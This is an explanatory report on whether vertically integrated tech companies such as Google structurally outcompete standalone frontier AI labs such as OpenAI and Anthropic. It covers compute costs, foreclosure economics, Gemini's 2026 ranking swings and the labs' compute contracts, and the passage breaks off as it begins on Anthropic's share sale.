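# Do vertically integrated tech giants structurally outcompete standalone frontier AI labs?

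## Why might owning the chips, data centres and products help an AI company?

A full-stack AI company owns chips, data centres, models and the products through which people use those models. Economists call this vertical integration, and Google is the fullest example. A standalone lab's main business is its own models, and it buys most of its computing power from others. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both build frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Both also rely on suppliers that invest in them and compete with them. Some economists and analysts expect the full-stack companies to win because of what they own.

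### The layers and who owns them

AI models run on specialised chips. Nvidia is the main seller of GPUs, the general-purpose type. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, with the chip firm Broadcom. It once kept TPUs for itself and its cloud customers but now also sells them to other companies. Amazon's counterpart is Trainium. Data centres house and power the chips, and the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Chips and data centres together provide compute, the computing power developers use to train and run models. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Distribution is how models reach users, through chatbots, search engines, office software, and the interfaces (APIs) through which software developers buy a model's output by the token, a fragment of a word.

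| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own TPUs, some GPUs | Own, some rented | Gemini | Search, Chrome, Gmail, YouTube, cloud |
| Microsoft | Some own, mostly bought | Own, some rented | Own, plus OpenAI's | Office, Windows, Edge, cloud |
| Amazon | Own Trainium, plus GPUs | Own | Own, but sells mostly Anthropic's | Cloud, online shop |
| Meta | Some own, mostly bought | Own, some rented | Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
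| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Bought | Own | Grok | X |
| OpenAI | Mostly bought or rented | Mostly rented | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Mostly bought or rented | Mostly rented | Claude | Claude apps, other companies' clouds |

Only Google is strong in every column. Amazon designs chips and runs a vast cloud, yet Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, estimate that 80–90% or more of the customers of Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, use Anthropic's. (They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells such estimates to investors.)

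Even Google depends on outside suppliers for its chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into a working AI chip, that ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and that three firms make all the fast memory. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, but it still pays the margins of these suppliers.

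### No supplier's margin to pay

A company that supplies its own compute avoids the profit that a lab renting compute pays its supplier on top of the supplier's costs. This is the simplest argument for integration, though it is weaker than it looks.

As an illustration, a chip-hour might cost $1.00 to supply and sell to outsiders for $1.60. A standalone lab pays $1.60 for it. An owner that uses the hour for its own model pays $1.00 in cash but gives up the $0.60 profit it would have made by selling the hour. With this opportunity cost included, the hour costs the owner $1.60 too. The owner's AI division appears to have lower costs because its cloud division gave up that profit.

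The saving is still real in two situations. If the capacity would otherwise go unsold, the owner gives up nothing by using it. And if the outside buyer is a rival, the sale may harm the owner. Suppose a rival lab would use the hour to win customers worth $0.70 of profit to the owner. Selling the hour would bring in $0.60 but lose the owner $0.70, so the owner is better off keeping it.

Google was short of computing capacity in 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call it "the ultimate supply-constrained business", a company trying to compete with Amazon in cloud, Nvidia in hardware and the labs in models without building enough capacity for all three. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, says in Sequoia's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Google was paying xAI about $11 an hour for each GPU it rented. A company that rents at that price has plenty of other uses for its own chips,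 so the opportunity cost of each one is high.

Integration can also remove a layer of mark-up. When a supplier and its customer both have market power, each adds its own mark-up, so the final price is higher and their total profit lower than if one firm ran both stages. Economists call this double marginalisation. To continue the example, suppose customers buy (4 − p) million chip-hours' worth of answers at a price of p dollars an hour. A lab paying its supplier $1.60 an hour maximises its profit by charging $2.80. It sells 1.2 million hours and earns $1.44 million, while the supplier earns $0.72 million, for a total of $2.16 million. An integrated firm with costs of $1.00 an hour maximises its profit by charging $2.50, selling 1.5 million hours and earning $2.25 million.

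This gain shrinks when compute is scarce. The extra 0.3 million hours must then be taken from another buyer willing to pay $1.60 an hour, so the integrated firm should treat $1.60 as its cost and will also charge $2.80. Separate firms can also remove the double mark-up by contract, if the supplier charges $1.00 an hour and takes its profit as a fixed fee.

The case of the rival buyer leads to a harsher possibility. Foreclosure is a supplier's refusal or worsening of supply to a customer that competes with it. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a version that needs no price increase: a company sells access to its model, runs its own application on the same model, and gives rival applications slower or more limited service. In the model this pays when

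α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the business that the supplier can take from its rivals. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m, the supplier's profit margin on its own application, and s, the market share of each rival. It also rises with S, the supplier's own market share, until the supplier has somewhat more than half the market, then falls because few customers are left to win. The right side is the access fees that the supplier loses when badly served rivals leave. Here p is the access price, ρ is the chance that a rival stays in the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to quality, and q is the quality the rival receives. Where customers can switch easily, η is high and foreclosure costs the supplier more than it brings in.

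Besanson wrote the model for applications that depend on AI models. A cloud company that supplies a lab faces the same trade-off, but the equations don't directly measure its incentive. Standalone labs can also have a strong incentive to foreclose. When Besanson fills in rough values for four companies, Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives.

### Chips and models designed together

A developer who knows the details of a chip and its network can design a model to suit them. A chip multiplies matrices in blocks of a fixed size, so a model whose internal matrices fit those blocks wastes less of the chip's capacity. The networks that connect chips also matter. Patel told Sequoia that Nvidia's fastest links join 72 GPUs through switches, while Google's join about 8,000 TPUs without switches, so data must pass through other chips on the way. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tailored its V3 model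 to Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Patel says TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly.

Patel says that a twofold gain at each of three layers (model, software and chip) would multiply to eightfold, but that designing the three together gives a hundredfold gain. He doesn't mean the hundredfold figure literally, and the closest the interview comes to a measurement is a roughly 30-fold improvement in running DeepSeek's model between two generations of Nvidia chips. That improvement happened even though the chip and the model belong to different companies.

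The main objection is that a lab can design its models for a chip without owning it. OpenAI tunes its models to successive generations of Nvidia chips, and Anthropic, by Patel's account, trains mostly on TPUs and does much of its inference on Trainium and GPUs. An owner also gets a say over the next chip, but a large enough customer can often get some of that too.

A chip specialised for current models may suit later ones poorly. Patel reports that researchers at the labs do not know what architecture they will be using in a year, while a chip is an investment for about five years. Google seems to take this risk seriously, since it runs three separate TPU design programmes and still uses GPUs for some of its work.

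Ownership does help with hold-up. Suppose a lab spends a year fitting its model to one supplier's chip. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier can charge more because it knows that leaving would be expensive. A lab that expects this will tailor its model less in the first place and lose some of the benefit. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists relief from hold-up among the benefits of integration. The value of that relief depends on how hard it is to switch chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that moving a model to Trainium typically takes days, and AI now writes much of the chip-specific code. But redesigning a model to run well on a new chip takes more work than getting it to run at all, so hold-up has probably become a smaller problem but not disappeared.

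### Profits from other businesses

Google can pay for AI out of search advertising, Amazon out of its cloud and Meta out of social media. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The OECD also expects integrated firms to cope better than smaller rivals if energy costs rise or financing becomes harder to get. Google's accounts show how one part of a company can support another. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Alphabet, Google's parent, recorded $5.4 billion of costs in the first quarter of 2026, mainly for shared AI research, under a heading outside its cloud business. The cloud unit therefore books the revenue from selling Gemini to developers without the cost of training it.

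A company that funds AI with profits from its other businesses, though, is spending money it could have returned to shareholders. By 2026, those profits were no longer enough to fund the spending. Patel notes that Google raised new capital from investors despite its profits, and that Meta's share price fell when it announced plans to do the same.

Outside investors have funded some labs that caught up quickly. Korinek and Vipra give the example of xAI, which had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. A lab with a successful model can also fund its compute from revenue. Patel calculates that a lab with a 75% gross margin could pay twice as much for compute and still have a 50% margin. A rich parent company therefore matters most when a lab's revenue falls short or investors become less willing to fund it.

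### Ready-made distribution

A vertically integrated company can put its model in front of people who weren't looking for one. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) describes how the owner of a browser or messaging app could make its own model the default, as browser makers already do with search engines, and use a person's location and browsing history to improve the answers. A standalone lab has to attract each user itself or pay another company for access to them.

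Being the default has not helped AI products much so far. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, though OpenAI had no browser or office suite of its own to distribute it. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Office and into GitHub, its site for programmers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues judge that both versions "failed to create traction". Labs can also pay other companies for distribution, as Anthropic does by giving Amazon a share of the revenue from customers it reaches through Amazon's Bedrock service.

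In theory, owning the products that use its model can also hurt an AI company. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a developer and a separate company that builds products on its model with a single firm that does both. The merged firm saves the fee between the two and adapts the model more thoroughly, but it is tied to the in-house model even if a rival's later becomes cheaper to adapt. The merger raises profits and benefits users when experience with one model makes further work on that model much easier, but it can leave everyone worse off when such experience helps little. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models but began selling Claude too, which suggests that it prefers to keep a choice of models.

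### What economists say about scale and concentration

Korinek and Vipra argue that if training costs grow faster than the market, there will be room for fewer and fewer developers. A developer must spend heavily on training before it sells anything, and spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. Serving one more request costs little by comparison, and the same model can serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra add that a lab with better models will use them to build the next ones sooner, which could turn a small lead into a large one.

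All this favours whichever company is big or ahead, which could be a well-funded standalone lab as easily as Google. They say integration can remove double mark-ups and hold-up, but can also let a company with market power shut rivals out. They also acknowledge that there was little sign of concentration in late 2024, when prices barely covered the cost of running the models and 16 labs had built models better than the original GPT-4.

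Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on ownership. They expect secrecy and patents to fail as barriers, because the science is widely known and staff change jobs. They expect control to come from complementary assets, the things a company needs to make money from an invention. They list six: compute, the ability to serve models at scale, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and improvement from users' feedback. They predict that incumbents with a tight hold on such assets will dominate the model layer and confine newcomers to building applications on top, as in the smartphone industry.

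OpenAI and Anthropic have not been confined in that way. A lab can build some of the six assets itself and rent compute, so access has mattered more than ownership. Azoulay and colleagues partly allowed for this, warning that new techniques can reduce an asset's value. They also thought the best hope for an open market was for a "rogue" giant to give its models away, and they had Meta in mind. Meta then changed course, and Xu and colleagues note that it launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chinese developers have taken Meta's place. By Akimitsu's count, their downloadable models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

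Newer work is divided on whether the industry has begun to concentrate. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an economic model in which the industry tips towards natural monopoly once user feedback improves an AI model fast enough, relative to how quickly the data lose value. Korinek and Vipra had doubted that user data was the main source of better models, and the OECD's figures show no tipping. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and few kept that position for more than a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to grow, because a few companies continue to control chips and cloud computing.

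Akimitsu goes further and says that the debate focuses on the wrong layer. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly; US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index is about 1,150 for frontier model use and 1,410 for cloud, compared with 4,174 for fast memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging. The figure for models relies on OpenRouter alone, which misses everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys from a lab directly, so it probably understates concentration. The figures for memory and packaging don't have that weakness, and they describe bottlenecks that full-stack companies face too.

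### Who earns the profit if models become alike?

Much of the disagreement is about whether models will be commoditised, meaning that rival models become so alike that buyers choose on price and convenience. If so, models will earn little, and profit will go to the owners of chips, clouds and distribution. The labs that make the best models will do well if buyers keep paying extra for them, even if those labs rent everything else.

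"We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", an internal Google memo leaked in May 2023, argued that open developers would overtake both companies. Azoulay and colleagues argue that profit goes to the owners of the assets around the model. Patel disagrees, and told Sequoia that most of the labs' revenue and use has been on their best model, even when its price went up.

The evidence on sales to developers favours Patel so far. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that frontier models bring in the vast majority of revenue from AI sold through APIs. They put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at −94% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and the mid-60s by spring 2026, and a commodity seller's margins do not usually rise like that. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, an article from the software organisation Mozilla in Tech Policy Press, reports that open models account for about a third of the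 world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. On those figures, closed models bring in roughly twelve times as much per unit of work.

Integrated companies can also earn the premium for frontier models. Google does so with Gemini and keeps what it earns, whereas a standalone lab that sells through another company's cloud shares the premium with the cloud's owner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Amazon made an operating margin of about 55% on Bedrock in early 2026, mostly by selling Claude. Labs and clouds were both earning well in a year when demand for the best models exceeded the supply of compute. A glut of compute would lower cloud prices, and a lab that fell behind the frontier would lose its premium but still have to pay for the capacity it had ordered.

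## Have the companies that own the whole stack built better models?

The record so far is mixed for Google and poor for Meta, SpaceX and Amazon, which also own large parts of the stack. Google can run models more cheaply than a rival using Nvidia's chips, but it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026 before it caught up in the autumn. The other three ended the year further behind.

### How much Google's chips save

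In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) of SemiAnalysis published the first outside inference test of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. The TPU was slower than the Nvidia chips at most settings, and its price advantage came from a lower cost per hour.

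The gap widened at slower output speeds. At about 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 and 2.4 seconds on the Nvidia chips.

These figures use the cost to an outside company that buys TPUs. Google's own cost is lower, at about $1.03 per chip-hour according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*, which raises the TPU's advantage over the B200 from 50% to 77%. The two percentages imply that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour, 17% more than Google. If these estimates are right, a buyer gets most of the TPU's saving without owning Google's stack. A lab that rents TPUs saves less because it also pays the cloud provider's margin.

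The September test had limits. Google's engineers helped tune the software. Nvidia's chips kept the lead in a 4-bit format, which is cheaper but makes answers somewhat worse, and its 72-chip racks delivered about 30% more per dollar at moderate response times. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports November tests on longer tasks, typical of AI agents. On Qwen3.5, the TPU now beat Nvidia's racks at every speed in the 8-bit format and roughly equalled their 4-bit results. On GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, Nvidia was still cheaper in the 4-bit format.

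Google's rivals also use its chips. Shan and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Oracle as TPU customers. A year earlier, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) called Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 Opus the two best models in the world and noted that both ran mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Gemini 3 came from Google, a full-stack company, and Claude 4.5 Opus came from Anthropic, a standalone lab.

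### What Google's other businesses pay for

Google's second measurable advantage is money. Its cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Cloud operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and Alphabet said sales of TPU systems were a meaningful part of the growth.

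Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled to $51.4 billion in the same quarter. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this was 121% of the cash from the company's operations. Alphabet covered the difference by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. Gerut adds that Alphabet had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June and expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its share price fell more than 11% after the results, partly because search revenue growth had slowed to 12%.

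Google now depends on investors' patience too, but less than a standalone lab does, because its operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in three months. If chips and money determined who built the best model, Google should have led throughout the year.

### Google's lead, slump and recovery

Gemini 3 Pro put Google in front in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported immediate praise for its reasoning and coding, after three years of analysts describing Google as behind. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) describes it as arguably the best model in the world at the time and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in response.

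Updates from Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Gemini, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). In April, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, to move faster. In May, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). Internal tests had shown that the model still lagged in areas such as coding. Kan and colleagues say Google then dropped the model without an announcement. They placed Gemini eighth or ninth among model families in early August, with Meta, xAI and the best Chinese developers all ahead of it.

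Senior researchers were leaving at the same time. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind current language models, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, had left by early July. On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of Gemini's technical leaders, left to found a company with three other senior researchers, including his fellow Gemini leader Oriol Vinyals. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge. He was the only Gemini co-lead still at Google (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*).

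Two days later Kan and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the top again "have dropped to zero". They had already told clients that Meta and xAI would probably pass Google by the end of the year. Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, thought that Google was six months behind in coding and might never lead again, but that this probably didn't matter because competition had shifted to putting AI to practical use.

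The forecast of zero proved wrong within twelve weeks. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index by the company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests of each model into one score. Rijo (2026) also noted Carbon's lead in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. However, only selected users had access to Carbon, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, soon took first place. Gemini 4 Neon, released later that month, ranked third behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

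Google had therefore returned to the frontier without securing a lasting lead, though it did have a price advantage. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent for about half the cost per task. Cheap TPUs may explain part of the difference in cost, but so may a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

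Integration helped Google withstand the slump more than it helped Google avoid it. The slump did little visible harm to Google's business. Cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and the Gemini app grew from about 650 million to more than a billion monthly users in a year. A standalone lab with the eighth-best model would have had no cloud business to support it and no search engine or phone software to bring in users.

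### Why did Gemini fall behind?

#### Chips for customers

Kan and colleagues blame the way Google divides its chips. Gemini's developers and Google Cloud wanted the same TPUs, and Google Cloud got priority. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of all TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, on top of the TPUs that Anthropic rents. The contracts are long, so Google can't take the chips back if its own researchers need them. Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, have been renting out spare capacity on terms that let them reclaim it.

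Google had a strong financial reason to sell. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter, but they expect sales of TPUs and outside AI services to reach almost $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. Using its own chips therefore carries a very large opportunity cost for Google.

The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers for computing power, and that access to chips affected which projects they chose and which leaders they sided with. Google replied that it had a rigorous process for allocating compute. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, said that "every TPU has three suitors" and that a speculative project is in a tough position against a customer who brings in revenue.

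The timing doesn't fit the estimate about Anthropic very well, because those shipments began in the third quarter of 2026, when Gemini was already months behind. Earlier rentals may have held Gemini back, but it recovered and reached the frontier while Google was supplying Anthropic and finding more buyers. In the week that Carbon reached first place, Parekh reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle would offer them on its cloud.

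#### Culture

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, thinks Google lost the model race to OpenAI and Anthropic because of differences in company culture, despite its vast data and engineering ability, according to *谷歌什么都不缺，模型还是被OpenAI和Anthropic打趴下* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Kan and colleagues agree, and call Google bureaucratic, slow and timid. Their best example is that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google did not let DeepMind release it for fear of disrupting Google's main business.

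The chatbot example suggests that integration itself can be a disadvantage, because a company with a profitable search engine has more to lose from a product that might replace it. Culture is a weaker explanation of what happened in 2026. Google led in November 2025, fell behind and then led again eleven months later, and a company's culture seldom changes that fast. Culture could explain why Google reacted late, but the recovery is evidence against the claim that culture made Google unable to lead.

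#### Lost staff

Kan and colleagues also point to departures from the reinforcement learning teams. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Much recent progress in coding comes from this method, so losing those people could explain why Gemini was weak at coding. But the best-known departures came after Gemini had fallen behind, and some people may have left for that reason.

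Google's recovery without Dean, Shazeer and the others doesn't prove that their departure was harmless. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article on two interviews with Kavukcuoglu, reports his explanation that the team had chosen its research directions six or seven months earlier. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google then. Any damage from losing them may not appear until the 2027 models.

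#### Google's own account

Kavukcuoglu credits recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successor, an approach Brin had pushed hard. AI agents now control some of the compute for Gemini's development and use it to run experiments, but Google hasn't automated the whole cycle of forming hypotheses, testing them and training the next model. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests algorithms, freed about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and cut the training time of Gemini models by about 1%, according to DeepTech深科技.

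Such gains are useful but far too small to explain a move from eighth place to first. Google may not have described the more important experiments. But Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI heavily in their research, so that alone can't explain why Google gained on them. Kavukcuoglu also has an interest in crediting the work he leads.

His timeline puts the decisive choices months before the August reorganisation, which weakens the popular story that the reorganisation rescued Gemini. It suggests a simpler explanation of the whole year. Research takes many months to reach a product, so a few poor choices can set a developer back half a year and a few good ones can make up the lost time. The OECD's finding that few developers keep the lead for more than a few months fits this explanation well.

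### Meta, SpaceX and Amazon

Google is a single case, and the other large companies, each of which owns part of the stack, provide a further test.

Meta has the money and the users, and it told investors in January 2026 that it planned $115–135 billion of capital spending for the year. It introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, gave Muse Wonder 44 points on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, which may be better. Meta did well among cheap models, as Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

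xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. It can train on posts from X, and it has Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, treats as the world's largest AI data centre. Even so, Elon Musk said in November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which is itself a step below Fable 5.2. International Business Times UK (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, also reports his prediction that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Google and Anthropic, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be what held Grok back.

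*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Amazon's new model, Ergo, passed 65% of the tasks in the company's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Ergo cost a tenth as much, and Amazon designed it to compete with cheap Chinese models, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Amazon could build a frontier model if it tried. Amazon and Microsoft also have less reason to try while they earn so much from selling other developers' models.

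These companies show that money, data centres and users are not enough to produce the best model. They are weaker evidence about whether designing chips and models together helps, because Meta and xAI buy most or all of their chips. Google is the main test of that.

### The Chinese comparison

China has both kinds of developer. Alibaba has a cloud, a chip-design unit, online shops and the Qwen models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a cloud and the widely used Doubao chatbot. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are much closer to standalone labs.

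The smaller companies have kept up. Kan and colleagues rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 above what they had heard of Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's Ergo on two coding tests. Ibarra and colleagues report that when Google adapted its TPU software for outside customers, it started with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and planned to add Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 next. Google's selection is only a rough sign of demand, but two of the three models come from standalone labs.

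The contrast between integrated companies and standalone labs is less clear in China because the tech giants own shares in some of the labs. Alibaba disclosed in its 2024 annual report that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million, though later funding rounds may have reduced that share. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Zhipu. DeepSeek is the most clearly independent lab, since it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that paid for its early models.

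US export controls also limit how much large Chinese companies can gain from their wealth, because they cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that DeepSeek already serves a substantial part of the traffic for one model on Huawei's chips. However, Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Chinese labs have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 restricts. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips entirely. Alibaba and ByteDance would suffer too, but they could reserve the chips in their own clouds for their own models, so ownership could then matter more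 in China than it has so far.

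## How do OpenAI and Anthropic get computing power and money, and what does it cost them?

OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their computing power through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity over several years. They pay from sales where they can, and otherwise with money from investors, lenders and often the suppliers themselves. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the industry's signed contracts at full face value. OpenAI's total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's $671.5 billion, while those of Microsoft, the next largest buyer, total $70.9 billion. If demand disappoints, a full-stack company can build less, since it builds much of its own capacity, but a lab may still have to pay for the capacity it signed for.

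### OpenAI's changing deal with Microsoft

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud supplier. It later raised its investment to about $13 billion and built OpenAI's models into its own products. But OpenAI eventually wanted more compute than Microsoft was prepared to build. In January 2025 Microsoft swapped its exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to supply any new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business.

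Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, but later funding rounds have diluted that share. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The companies loosened the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud, although its products normally reach Azure first. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would offer its most advanced models through Google Cloud, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026).

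OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show that it still depended heavily on Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

Microsoft has hedged as well, by investing in Anthropic and building its own models. Since August 2025 it has released models under the name MAI, from a team led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The October 2025 agreement also lets Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) without OpenAI. Even if the MAI models are weaker than OpenAI's, they can take over routine work in Office at a lower cost and give Microsoft an alternative when the licence runs out.

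### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI's largest contract is now with Oracle, at about $300 billion, for data centres in its Stargate programme. AIStockWire also lists $248 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised Amazon. Anthropic's part is about $110 billion, so OpenAI's is about $138 billion. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon therefore account for about 94% of OpenAI's commitments by value.

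OpenAI's deals with chip makers involve shares and guarantees as well as purchases:

- **Nvidia** signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of its systems. (The industry measures large orders by the electricity the chips will draw.) In early 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead. It has also given credit support for OpenAI's site in Ohio, which means that it stands behind some of the payments so that others will finance the project.
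- **AMD**, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in October 2025 to supply 6 gigawatts. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for a cent each as OpenAI takes delivery and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.
- **Broadcom** is developing a chip that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two companies planned in October 2025 to install 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

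The Broadcom chip would put OpenAI in a position like Google's with the TPU, paying Broadcom's margin but not Nvidia's.

OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, though The Information could not establish the terms (*OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) describes the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly, which suggests that OpenAI wants to use the chips and not only to gain bargaining power with Nvidia. OpenAI might be able to get them through Oracle, which is adding TPUs to its cloud (Deutscher, 2026, *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*).

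OpenAI can't yet pay for all this from sales. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, before the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year over about five years, while OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes to $40 billion a year. OpenAI needs rapid growth, new investors or easier terms. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $730.4 billion it could cancel.

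### How Anthropic spreads its work

Anthropic has had to disclose far more. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October and amended it in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

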